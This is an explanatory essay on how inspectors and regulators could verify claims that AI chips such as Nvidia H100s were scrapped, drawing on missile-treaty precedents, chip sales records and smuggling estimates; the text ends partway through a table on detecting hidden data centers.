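# Verifying claims that AI chips were scrapped: recycler records, serial numbers and expected losses

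## What a claim that AI chips were scrapped says, and how it can be false

A scrapping claim is a statement by an owner of AI chips, or by a state, that it has destroyed or recycled some of them. An AI chip here means a processor built for training and running AI models, together with the memory packaged beside it. The usual example is the Nvidia H100, which came out in 2022, and writers on the subject often convert other chips into "H100-equivalents", units of computing capacity equal to one H100. Scrapping is usually routine, since chips break and newer ones do the same work with less electricity. It matters to outsiders when someone other than the owner is counting the chips, because the gap in the rack looks the same whether a chip was shredded or moved to a hidden data center.

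The declaring party is the owner or state that makes the claim, and the verifier is whoever tests it, such as an inspectorate, a rival state, a regulator or an auditor. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls these roles the Prover and the Verifier. Few people have written specifically about the scrapping of AI chips. The subject comes up in occasional footnotes and treaty paragraphs, and much of the relevant evidence comes from work on arms control, electronics recycling and reliability statistics that wasn't about AI chips.

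### From die to rack, and after

The innermost layer of the hardware is the die, a piece of silicon not much bigger than a postage stamp, which does the arithmetic. The chipmaker joins the die and several stacks of fast memory into one package. The package sits on a circuit board with the components that feed it power. In the common H100 server, eight such boards plug into a larger baseboard, and the server also contains ordinary processors, network cards and fans. Several servers fill a rack.

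A data center manager may count AI hardware in racks, an accountant in servers, and a recycler in pallets or kilograms. A verifier wants to count chip packages, because a package is roughly the smallest unit that another data center could reuse. A record that an eight-chip server was scrapped therefore shows that eight chips were scrapped only if somebody looked inside. The serial number printed on a board or box can also be separated from the chip it came with.

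Six things can happen to a chip after it leaves service. A technician can repair it and put it back. The owner can return it under warranty, and the seller may send a replacement and keep the old chip, perhaps to refurbish it. The owner can also store it or sell it. A recycler (a firm that takes retired equipment for resale, dismantling or destruction) can take the server apart and sell any parts that still have value, or it can crush, shred or melt the chip package. Only destroying the package permanently removes the computing capacity, but an owner can use "scrapped", "recycled", "retired" or "disposed of" for several of the other outcomes without feeling that it has lied.

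A claim that chips were scrapped is hard to check when they might be in storage instead. AI chips need racks, cooling and networking to run, so an owner can easily show that stored ones are idle. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), give the example of chips stacked on a table. But the owner could rack them again next month. Avellar and Grunewald, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), describe a way of locating chips by timing their replies to trusted servers, and note that it works only once a chip is installed and networked. This method therefore can't distinguish a stored chip from a scrapped one, since neither replies.

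### The accounts

A verifier can put every chip that a party ever acquired under one of five headings:

acquired = in service + in storage + transferred + destroyed + unaccounted for

or, in letters, A = S + K + T + D + U. The equation always balances, because the last term takes whatever the others leave over. Unaccounted-for chips are those which the party is known to have acquired, but which the verifier has neither found in service or storage nor seen evidence of transfer or destruction for. The term describes the state of the verifier's knowledge. A chip that a recycler honestly melted without keeping a record belongs under U, next to a chip that is training a model in a basement.

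Now suppose that the party claims to have destroyed f more chips than it did, and that the verifier believes it. The accounts become

A = S + K + T + (D + f) + (U − f)

and the total has not moved. The false claim has shifted f chips from "unaccounted for" to "destroyed", and no amount of adding up will bring it to light. The other terms are easier to check. An inspector can walk up to a chip in service or in storage, and a transfer has a second party with books of its own. For a destroyed chip there may be fragments and paperwork, but the chip itself should be missing, which is also what the verifier would observe if the party had hidden it.

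*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sketches a hypothetical agreement with much the same structure. Parties would have to keep data-center-quality chips in production facilities, data centers, storage facilities or "elimination facilities", or in time-limited transit between them. Elimination would be the only lawful way to remove a chip from the accounts, so a party that wanted chips outside the system would have a reason to fake eliminations.

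All this assumes that the verifier knows A, which is hard to establish because some customers buy from Nvidia, some from server builders, and some from a scattered network of small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald point out that American export filings record cumulative shipments, not what is in a building today. The general recordkeeping rules do not require inventory logs, although operators with Data Center Validated End User status must keep them and report twice a year. The US government may therefore have a fair idea of the left-hand side for a given buyer but know very little about the right-hand side. A party whose chips were never counted in A also has no need to claim that they were scrapped. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that monitoring is only as effective as its coverage of the total stock of chips, and leaves the question of coverage to other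 work.

### Five ways to be wrong

In the simplest case, the owner records a chip as destroyed but keeps it in a warehouse, or sends it to a forbidden buyer or an undeclared data center. This can happen very late in the process. One route in Baker's list is to divert chips from the elimination facility itself, "by falsely reporting that chips have been melted".

A party might also shred a substitute, such as an older processor, a dead board or a dummy, using the paperwork of a chip that it keeps. A recent case involved a similar trick, though for inspection rather than scrapping. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines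 that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that equipment operates. That test would have exposed the replicas, but it is of little use at a recycler, where machines aren't expected to work.

A claim that a chip was scrapped can become false if someone later repairs the chip. The owner wrote it off as broken, perhaps sincerely, but the fault may have been in the power components on the board, with the chip package undamaged. A warranty exchange can also make the records false. If the owner lists the returned chip as scrapped and never records the replacement as an acquisition, the declared total still looks right, but the owner has a working chip that is missing from the records.

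A recycler's report can be true even if the AI chips were salvaged first. The recycler may have destroyed a server after someone removed its eight boards, or a board after a workshop removed the chip package.

Finally, a claim can count one destruction twice. A recycler signs a certificate of destruction, a statement that it destroyed the listed items, then passes the load to a smelter that signs another. The owner then uses the two certificates to account for different chips. This can also happen by accident. If one record lists chips by server and another lists them by board, the same eight chips can be counted as sixteen.

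An owner can make a false claim in good faith, having paid for destruction while the recycler secretly sells the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) puts the cost of sixteen H100s at around $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each, and even a fraction of that would tempt a scrap dealer. The motive doesn't affect the count of hidden chips, but the kind of error does. Each working chip that someone diverts adds one to the hidden stock, while a batch of broken chips adds only as many as someone can repair.

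### Who needs to know

States that had agreed to limit AI development would demand the strongest evidence that chips had been scrapped. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, parties would register every cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, with serial or other unique identifiers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice of any transfer and treat decommissioned chips as working until the treaty's technical body had certified their destruction. Under such a register, every missing chip would have to be explained, and scrapping is one of the few possible explanations. Shavit (2023) addresses the problem in a footnote to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, saying that in the "rare scenario" where one owner's chips are lost or destroyed beyond recognition in large numbers, the verifier can investigate whether the owner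 is lying.

None of this is law. Scher and colleagues offer their text as an illustration and call its numbers guesses, Baker says his scheme is not a policy suggestion, and Harack and colleagues analyze potential agreements. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) include an international chip registry among the illustrative mechanisms in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, but say they disagree significantly with one another about which of these, if any, would be desirable.

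Export controls already exist, and smugglers evade them. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reports an April 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The width of that range suggests how hard it is to count smuggled chips. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, a new US rule adds licensing requirements for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements.

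An agency that enforces such rules will encounter scrapping claims as soon as it asks about particular chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose that officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. Honest owners will sometimes have to reply that they scrapped a chip, and smugglers will want to use the same excuse. Under the chain of custody in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the latest recorded holder is liable for a diverted chip. If regulators accept a certificate of destruction as the end of the chain, the holder has a strong incentive to obtain one, whether genuine or false.

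Lenders and insurers face the same question on a smaller scale. A lender that took chips as collateral wants to know that they still exist, and an insurer that paid out on a destroyed chip wants to know that it hasn't been resold. Both can charge more to cover a moderate risk of being cheated, but a state that fears a secret training run may have no comparable way to offset that risk.

### A worked case

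In this invented example, a party acquired 100,000 H100s three years ago. It now declares 88,000 in service and 12,000 scrapped, which leaves none in storage or transferred. Recyclers' records cover 10,000 of the 12,000. If the verifier accepts the 100,000 and the 88,000 for now, whether the accounts balance depends on how many of the other 12,000 it believes were scrapped.

| | As declared | Recyclers' records accepted | No scrapping accepted |
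|---|---|---|---|
| In service | 88,000 | 88,000 | 88,000 |
| In storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transferred | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroyed | 12,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Unaccounted for | 0 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Acquired | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of half a million H100s shipped in 2023 and 1.5 to 2 million in 2024, so the invented party's purchase would equal a fifth of the 2023 total. The missing chips are a small part of that purchase, but they could be enough to reach the training limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, whose draft would ban runs above 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s need about a week for a run of 10^22 operations. At the same efficiency per chip, which a larger cluster might not quite reach, 2,000 working H100s would reach the limit in about six days and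 12,000 in just under one. There is already disagreement about whether the verifier should start from the middle or the right-hand column of the table.

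## The case for counting chips as working until inspectors see them destroyed

Scher and colleagues would start from the right-hand column, where the verifier accepts none of the scrapping. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants states to halt the development of superintelligence. Under Article V, paragraph 7 of the draft treaty in their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a broken, defective or surplus chip counts as functional until the treaty's technical body coordinates certification of its destruction. The paragraph also forbids parties to destroy chips without oversight, and forbids anyone to salvage or resell the components without the technical body's permission. All 12,000 missing chips in the worked case would therefore still count as working, whatever the recyclers' records showed,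 and the party would have broken the treaty by shredding them without oversight.

The argument for counting chips as working until inspectors see them destroyed is mostly about timing. An inspector can pick up a chip, switch it on and identify it only before it is shredded. An honest owner loses little by waiting, since the draft limits training runs and where chips may be kept, so a dead chip on the register takes up shelf space but doesn't use up an allowance. Wrongly accepting that 2,000 working H100s are gone is much more serious, because their owner would still have enough computing power for a banned training run.

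The rule also makes unwitnessed destruction suspicious, because owners who know the rule in advance have no honest reason to shred chips before inspectors arrive. Iraq destroyed weapons in secret in 1991 and spent years failing to prove it. The verifier also doesn't need to know how often H100s fail or whether a particular recycler is honest, because only destruction that inspectors witness lowers the count.

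Small owners are hard to cover, since no inspectorate will send a team for one dead board. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that they can certify the destruction and make sure nobody repairs the chips for use in an unmonitored facility. They rate such storage and compensation programs as very useful to a government rounding up clusters of around 16 to 100 chips on its own territory, but only somewhat useful for convincing other countries. The lower rating makes sense, because those countries may distrust the government buying the chips.

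### Watching or waiting

Baker had sketched a looser scheme in 2023. In his "elimination inspections", inspectors are present while a facility destroys chips by a specified procedure, and unattended surveillance equipment records the site. Alternatively, a treaty could make owners store old chips long enough to become unusable or obsolete before they are destroyed. Baker lists this waiting period, combined with storage-site inspections and chip-factory monitoring, among the layers of verification that look capable of catching an attempted violation at least 90% of the time. The 90% figure is his judgment, and he doesn't say how long the waiting period should be.

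While chips sit in storage, inspectors can still count them, and nothing irreversible happens while the two sides argue. But waiting for chips to age can replace witnessed destruction only if old chips become harmless. The treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book on superintelligence, give the lifecycle of an AI chip as typically only a few years. That is a commercial lifetime, and a chip that is no longer profitable to run can still work.

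Suppose a party stores 2,000 H100s for five years, by which time new chips are ten times as fast. The stored chips would be worth at most 200 new ones commercially, and probably less after electricity costs. They would still reach the draft's training limit in about six days, because the limit is a fixed number of operations. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms and data let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computation. Unless the treaty also stops that research, a hidden H100 may therefore become more useful to a cheat over time.

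Prices don't reliably fall either. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* quotes a broker who claimed that one stack of the fast memory used in AI chips sold in China for a few hundred dollars a year ago and now sells for about $4,000. He is anonymous and describing an illegal market, so the figure deserves some suspicion. If he is roughly right, old packages could have become more tempting to sell while in storage.

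Storage seems a good way to hold chips until inspectors arrive, but a poor substitute for inspection. It might be enough in an export-control regime that aims to keep a rival some years behind, because five-year-old chips help the rival less. It can't help at all when a state leaves the treaty. The draft sets a 12-month notice period for withdrawal, during which the state must send its larger clusters abroad to approved custody or make them permanently inoperable, and many of those chips would be nearly new.

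### One batch from start to finish

Nobody has published a detailed procedure for the witnessed destruction of AI chips, so the example here combines the draft treaty with missile inspectors' practice. It assumes that the party in the worked case had instead retired its 12,000 chips under supervision, in twelve quarterly batches of 1,000.

The party first lists every chip in the batch, notifies the technical body and locks the chips in one room. After that, the list is final and the party can't add or swap chips. If it could still edit the list after learning which chips the inspectors meant to test, it could put genuine chips where they would look and dummies elsewhere. The inspectors also compare the list with the register, because every chip presented for destruction should already have been declared.

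Next, the inspectors read each chip's device identity, an identifier or cryptographic key held in the silicon, which is harder than a sticker to move to another chip. They have to do this before the chips are shredded, because the fragments of one H100 look like those of any other. An inspector who arrives afterwards might learn that a thousand chips were destroyed, but not which ones. The party could then have shredded cheap or already broken chips from an undeclared source and kept the ones on the list.

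New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, let inspectors read the identifying number on some missiles after they had been eliminated, because the number could survive on a cut-up casing. But a chip's device identity is destroyed along with the chip, so inspectors can't read it afterward.

Some chips will be too broken to respond when inspectors test them. The 1991 START treaty offers a useful precedent in its *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination* (US State Department, 1996). If inspectors couldn't tell what type of missile was in a canister, the owner had to settle the question, if necessary by taking the missile out. The owner of an unresponsive chip could likewise open the package far enough to expose the die. That would rule out an empty shell or an older model, but not a different broken H100. A cautious verifier would log unresponsive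 chips separately and keep on the register any that it still couldn't identify.

Then the party destroys the batch. Inspectors check that the machine is empty, and they keep each chip in sight between the reading station and the blades. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range, similarly required an inspector to watch a burning missile stage continuously until it finished burning.

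Inspectors check the shredded remains for broken silicon from both the processor and the memory. They need to work in small lots because they can weigh and pick through the remains of twenty packages, but can't count how many went into a heap of a thousand.

Finally, both sides sign a record that lists the chips' identities. The 1,000 chips move from "in storage" to "destroyed" in the accounts only after both have signed. Since each identity can leave the register only once, the party can't use a second certificate from a smelter to account for another 1,000 chips.

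### What has to be broken

Paragraph 7 allows chips to be destroyed or rendered "permanently inoperable" by approved methods, but Scher and colleagues leave those methods to an annex they haven't written. Baker refers only to specified procedures. Inspectors therefore have no agreed standard for how small the pieces of a destroyed chip should be.

Missile treaties offer a principle for deciding when a chip has been destroyed. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*, signed in December 1987 as part of the INF Treaty, aimed to "preclude the possibility of restoration". It required the parties to cut launchers and other equipment at places that were not assembly joints, because sections separated at a joint can be bolted back together, while a sawn beam is much harder to repair. Taking a chip package off its board, or separating the memory from the processor,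 only undoes a joint. A workshop could still use the parts, so the INF standard would require breaking the silicon itself.

Destruction has to reach the memory's silicon as well as the processor's. According to TechRadar's summary of a report by The Information in autumn 2026, workshops in Shenzhen are recovering stacks of high-bandwidth memory from finished packages and selling them, mostly to customers of Huawei. At six to eight stacks per AI chip and $4,000 a stack, the memory from one chip would sell for $24,000 to $32,000. The top of that range is about what a whole H100 cost in 2025. The comparison is loose because the quoted price is for a newer generation of memory than the H100 carries, but a recycler who crushed the processor and sold the memory could clearly make good money.

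The evidence is weaker than those prices suggest. The Information relied heavily on anonymous dealers and had no shipment volumes, seizures or failure rates. Other coverage described frequent failures. The president of Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese chip design firm that analysts had linked to an earlier version of the trade, said in 2025 that recovering the memory was impossible. The smugglers also assembled their packages to be taken apart later, which Nvidia does not do. So the reports don't show that a workshop can salvage memory from a discarded H100, but they make it unwise to assume that it can't. A verifier who insists on broken memory doesn't need to know whether salvage is possible.

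Disabling a chip electrically would be cleaner than shredding it and would fit the words "permanently inoperable". But a disabled chip looks like a working one, so the verifier must trust that nobody can reverse the change. Arms negotiators were wary of the same problem. The INF Treaty let each side disable no more than 15 missiles and put them on public display instead of destroying them.

### What the missile treaties required

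The INF Treaty is the best precedent for having inspectors watch weapons being destroyed. The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by 1991, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of fielding a new missile that violated it. That dispute was about production, so inspectors at an elimination site could not have prevented it. Inspectors at a shredder would likewise be unable to find chips that were never declared.

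START is a closer model for paragraph 7 because it already contained the presumption that an item counts until its owner has properly destroyed it. The treaty counted a missile silo under demolition as holding a deployed missile until a specified stage of the work was complete. An owner that judged an item "disabled beyond repair" still had to eliminate it under the ordinary procedures, including inspection. Scher and colleagues ask for much the same treatment of broken chips.

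| | INF Treaty (1987) | START (1991) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked just before destruction | Type and number | Type and number, plus the unique identifier for mobile missiles |
| Who watched | Inspectors at elimination facilities | Inspectors for mobile missiles; mainly satellites for silos |
| What the owner could remove first | Nuclear warhead device, guidance parts | Reentry vehicles, guidance electronics, fuel |
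| Written record | Signed by both sides | Confirmed by both sides |
| Accidental loss | Notice within 48 hours; right to inspect the spot | Notice from the owner |

START could rely on satellites to verify that silos had been destroyed, because a silo can't be moved and its owner had to leave the hole visible for 90 days afterward. START used on-site inspectors for mobile missiles, which can be driven away. Chips are much easier to move than missiles, and satellites can't see them.

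The rule in the third row would be dangerous if negotiators copied it. The missile treaties covered delivery systems, so they let owners keep the warheads. An equivalent rule for chips would let owners keep the memory and perhaps the boards, and those parts might be most of what a smuggler wanted.

START also dealt with equipment that its drafters had not provided for. Its procedure for bombers began with cutting off the tail, so it could not be used on a bomber without a tail. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the treaty, such aircraft would remain uneliminated until the two countries' joint commission had agreed on a method. New chip designs appear every year or two, and the same default would keep an unfamiliar chip on the register until someone worked out how to destroy it. Even when countries agree on a method, they can disagree about whether enough has been destroyed.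 Baker records that in 2001 Russia disputed whether the United States had destroyed enough of the stages of one type of missile.

Accidents are a weak point in both treaties. START accepted the owner's judgment that an item was lost, with no inspection in that clause. The INF Treaty was stricter and allowed inspectors to visit the site, but a visit to a crash site proves more about a missile than a visit to a burnt-out data center would prove about 500 small chips. Paragraph 7 makes no exception for accidents. Read literally, it would keep those 500 chips on the register forever unless the technical body agreed to certify their destruction from the burnt remains.

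The later treaties add less to the case. New START kept unique identifiers and inspections, but it let inspectors examine some missiles after elimination instead of watching it happen. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states have declared 97 weapons production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them, as Scher and colleagues point out. But the closest AI equivalent to destroying those factories would be closing a chip plant under supervision, which the draft covers in a separate rule.

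### Cost

Chip inspectors could have to track millions of small objects, far more than the few thousand large ones that missile inspectors tracked. Baker estimates, on rough assumptions, that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year when they take inventory at nuclear facilities. If the 1.5 to 2 million H100s shipped in 2024 were all retired in the same year, inspectors would have to examine ten to fifteen times that number to check every chip.

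Sampling reduces the work a great deal. Baker gives a formula for random checks, which for a single batch becomes

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − m/N)

where N is the number of chips in the batch, m the number of substitutes among them, p the desired chance of catching at least one, and n the number of chips to read. With 100 substitutes in a batch of 1,000, inspectors need to read only 22 chips for a 90% chance. With 10 substitutes they need about 230.

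A patient cheat would therefore slip 10 substitutes into each batch. Over twelve batches, that yields 120 hidden H100s, which could reach the draft's training limit in about 97 days by Scher and colleagues' figures. Inspectors who read just 20 chips from each batch would still have about a 91% chance of finding a substitute at some point in the three years. But they may not find one until the eleventh batch, after 100 real chips have been diverted. They also can't return later to check the chips they skipped, as they could in a storeroom, because those chips have been shredded.

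For a party of this size, reading every chip may be simplest. If each chip took two minutes, which is a guess, four stations could read 1,000 chips in a little over eight hours, once a quarter. Sampling would matter more for the largest owners.

The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) describes that treaty's verification as less costly and complex than the original START's, even though New START kept the database, notifications and inspections. But the United States and Russia had been inspecting each other's missiles for two decades by then. A first treaty on AI chips would probably resemble the more expensive START.

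### Secrets

AI companies would reasonably object to foreign inspectors near their hardware, because data centers hold model weights and customers' data. Baker expects some unease to remain even with good privacy protections, but says that states have accepted nuclear inspectors working near sensitive information.

Destruction is one of the easier inspections to host, because the owner no longer uses the chips and can move them off-site. Under both missile treaties, the parties carried out most eliminations at designated facilities, and New START's negotiators designed its data exchanges to keep inspectors out of submarine shipyards. A company could similarly remove the drives from its servers and send only the chip boards to a neutral site. The memory beside the processor loses its contents when the power goes off.

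The list itself would still reveal commercial information. Anyone who sees which chips a company retires each quarter can estimate how many it owns, how hard it runs them and how often that model fails. The failure rate would interest Nvidia's competitors. The draft has confidentiality rules for its inspectors, but commercial rivals might need stronger ones than governments do. The two sides would also have to test the machine that reads the chips' identities together before the first batch. The verifier will suspect that a machine built by the owner gives false answers, while the owner will suspect that one built by the verifier copies more than an identifier.

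### Chips that are already gone

The hardest objection to answer is that owners have been scrapping AI chips for years with no inspectors to witness it. If the verifier applies paragraph 7 to those chips, the party in the worked case will have 12,000 chips counted as working forever, even if it truthfully reported scrapping them. A state in that position might reasonably refuse to sign.

Negotiators could start the register from whatever the party can show on the first day, and treat older losses as a separate question. Scher and colleagues give parties 120 days to hand in their registers, and would post inspectors at the major data centers from the first day to prevent smuggling in the meantime. They also want governments to start tracking chips now, before any treaty exists, which would shrink the unexplained gap. These measures would not eliminate the gap, because a party that planned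 ahead would hide its chips before the talks began and call them old scrap. Monitoring future destruction, however carefully, would not expose this. The verifier has to use weaker evidence to say anything about those 12,000.

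## The case for relying on records, estimates and searches for hidden data centers

A verifier can't witness destruction that has already happened, but it can use business records to work out how many chips a party ever had, and it can search for data centers where any unaccounted-for chips might be running. Researchers who favor these methods accept that some chips will go undetected. They think a few hidden chips would do limited harm, and that hiding many thousands would leave traces in ledgers, power supplies and people's memories.

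### Records from before anyone had a reason to lie

Companies record chip sales to collect payment, honor warranties and file taxes. Most buyers weren't expecting a treaty when they bought their chips, so they had no reason to falsify the records to evade one. A buyer that later decided to hide some of its chips would have to alter its own records and those of the manufacturer, server builder, shipper and bank, some of them in other countries.

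Scher and colleagues want witnesses for future destruction, but they would use sales records to find the chips that already exist. In an appendix to their draft treaty, they propose collecting several years of these records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server builders such as Dell and Supermicro. Each country's authorities would compare the full records with the clusters that owners declare, while foreign inspectors would check samples. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified government projects bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Tracing is easier because there are few sellers. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

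In *Part III* of their series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a census of existing AI chips. The guarantees would rely on an extra processor on each new chip that would let the owner prove how it had used the chip. Older chips would lack this processor, so officials would count them from manufacturers' records and any government registries. Aarne and Petrie think the census could fairly easily reach very high coverage, because a few multinational companies hold the vast majority of the chips and export controls already require them to keep records. They don't expect it to be complete, since governments could press companies to falsify records, and nobody could conclusively prove that a state has no secret data center. But they think the uncounted computing power could shrink to a level comparable to other marginal sources, such as consumer graphics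 chips.

After the census, inspectors would visit randomly selected chips on the register to check that the listed owners still had them. When owners say they scrapped the selected chips, inspectors learn only how often owners make that claim. Aarne and Petrie rely on records mainly for the past. For new chips, they want failed devices to go to a trusted facility for destruction, which is close to the rule in the draft treaty.

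Records can make a false claim of scrapping hard to believe, as the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since its founding in 2023, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 across its sites. The missing 50,000 or so could be in China, in a warehouse or somewhere Nvidia didn't look, and Epoch AI allows for anything from zero to 50,000 having reached China. If Megaspeed claimed to have scrapped them, the claim would be very hard to believe, because it would mean that the company had thrown away more than a third of its purchases within about two years, most of them from Nvidia's newest generation.

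In the worked case, the 12,000 missing chips are only 12% of a three-year-old purchase. Sales records would confirm that the party bought 100,000 chips and would limit the possible hidden stock to 12,000, but they couldn't show what happened to the missing chips.

### Destroying a share of each side's chips

Accurate chip totals matter most for a simple deal that some people in AI safety have suggested. Once AI reached an agreed level of capability, the United States and China would each destroy a fraction of their chips. Inspectors could watch the destruction and wouldn't need to monitor what the remaining chips were computing. The deal would be wasteful because even old AI chips can do valuable work, unlike surplus nuclear warheads, which have almost no civilian use. Its supporters agree that a well-run comprehensive treaty would be better, because it would leave chips available for safety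 research and ordinary business. They like this deal as a fallback because it is much easier to verify.

Each side would have to know how many chips the other started with. Supporters guess that intelligence agencies could easily estimate this number to within 5%. They expect neither side to start concealing chips until fairly late, so normal records should exist, and governments that want a deal can help by sharing their records. Skeptics reply that public estimates are much less accurate. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip production by the research firm SemiAnalysis and the news agency Bloomberg differ by 50%, and skeptics doubt that intelligence agencies will do better than independent analysts in the next few years. China might also distrust records from American manufacturers, and the US might distrust Chinese ones, especially if the two sides were negotiating in a hurry.

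The size of the cut determines how much the disagreement matters. Suppose that a party hides a share h of its chips and destroys a share d of the rest. It should have kept 1 − d of its original stock, but it really keeps

(1 − d)(1 − h) + h = (1 − d) + dh

The excess is dh, or dh/(1 − d) as a proportion of what the deal permits. The table below applies this to a party that owns a million chips and hides 5% of them.

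| Share destroyed | Chips the deal permits | Chips really left | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900,000 | 905,000 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 500,000 | 525,000 | 5% |
| 90% | 100,000 | 145,000 | 45% |
| 99% | 10,000 | 59,500 | 495% |

The cuts don't reach hidden chips, so the hidden share of the remaining stock grows as the cuts deepen. An error as large as the gap between the two figures for Huawei's production would be far worse. If the higher figure is right and the party declares the lower one, it is hiding a third of its output. After a 90% cut, it would have four times as many chips as the deal permits. This is a pessimistic estimate, because the two figures cover only one company in one year, and errors for other makers and years might partly cancel out.

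A false scrapping claim is an easy way to create such an error, because it lowers the total from which the cut is calculated. If the party in the worked case declares 88,000 chips and destroys 90% of them, it keeps 8,800. If it had also secretly kept all 12,000 chips it claimed to have scrapped, it would have 20,800 instead of the permitted 10,000. If recyclers really destroyed 10,000 of those chips and it hid the other 2,000, it would have 10,800 instead of the permitted 9,000. With a 10% cut, hiding all 12,000 would leave it only 1.3% above the limit. Ordinary records could therefore be good enough for a shallow cut but dangerously weak for a deep one.

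### What smuggling does to the totals

The argument for trusting old records assumes that nobody had a reason to falsify them. People sending advanced chips to China have had a reason since October 2022, when the United States restricted those exports. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Its median estimate for the number of physical chips is lower, at 466,000, because many of them were more powerful than an H100.

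Epoch AI made two estimates of the same quantity. One starts where chips leave legal supply chains. Epoch added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and then allowed for allegations that are false, overstated or about chips that never arrived. For example, it assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro indictment went to China. It then scaled up the result to cover undetected smuggling.

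Nearly all of the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate comes from the detection rate, which it based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. In a rough version of the calculation, taking the midpoint of the ranges for Supermicro and Megaspeed reduces the 282,000 to about 190,000, and Epoch AI's median assumption that reports are 80% accurate reduces it to about 150,000. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is about 600,000, close to Epoch AI's median of 530,000. Changing only the detection rate to 80% gives about 190,000, and changing it to 10% gives 1.5 million. Those two figures nearly span Epoch AI's full range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI is also inconsistent about the rate, giving it as 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a footnote.

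The other estimate is based on the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal and sellers have to advertise. In 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors, and *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI multiplied 38 to 150 sellers for that year by annual sales of 204 to 12,000 chips each, with wider ranges for parts of 2025. It then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

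The rough agreement between the two methods is mildly reassuring, but they share some of the same cases. Epoch AI's combined range is narrower partly because Epoch AI averaged random draws from both methods, which lets high draws from one offset low draws from the other. Averaging doesn't help if both methods are wrong in the same direction. Earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk overlap with Epoch AI's, but they aren't independent evidence either, because ChinaTalk built on the Center's figures and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from the Center.

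This estimate is much less precise than the hoped-for 5%. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories. Adding the smuggled chips gives a total of roughly 1.5 to 2.8 million, with a middle value of about 1.9 million, even if the 1.2 million is exactly right. An intelligence agency could do much better because it has sources that Epoch AI lacks, but nobody has publicly shown that it can.

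### Looking for chips at work

Chips must be running to train a model, so verifiers can look for large numbers of chips in operation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes this search in its framework, which requires a verifier to establish that nobody has a hidden AI data center or a large, scattered collection of chips that could be used to break the rules. The framework covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months and does not guarantee that verifiers would catch smaller ones.

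Large data centers are hard to conceal because they use so much electricity. An H100 draws 700 watts, and almost all of that becomes heat. According to Scher and colleagues, a site with more than 10,000 H100s typically has a large footprint, electrical substations and a distinctive heat signature, all of which satellites can see. Hundreds of thousands of chips use about as much power as a small city and need high-capacity transmission lines. Burying the lines would take a long time, and satellites could see the digging. Inspectors could visit every site with an unusually high power draw, including aluminum smelters, to check that nobody had secretly converted it into a data center.

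Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method would be for checking on another country. The table lists some of those ratings and how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the draft treaty's training limit.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach the limit | Satellites and aircraft | Power monitoring | Sales records | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2–3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
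| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
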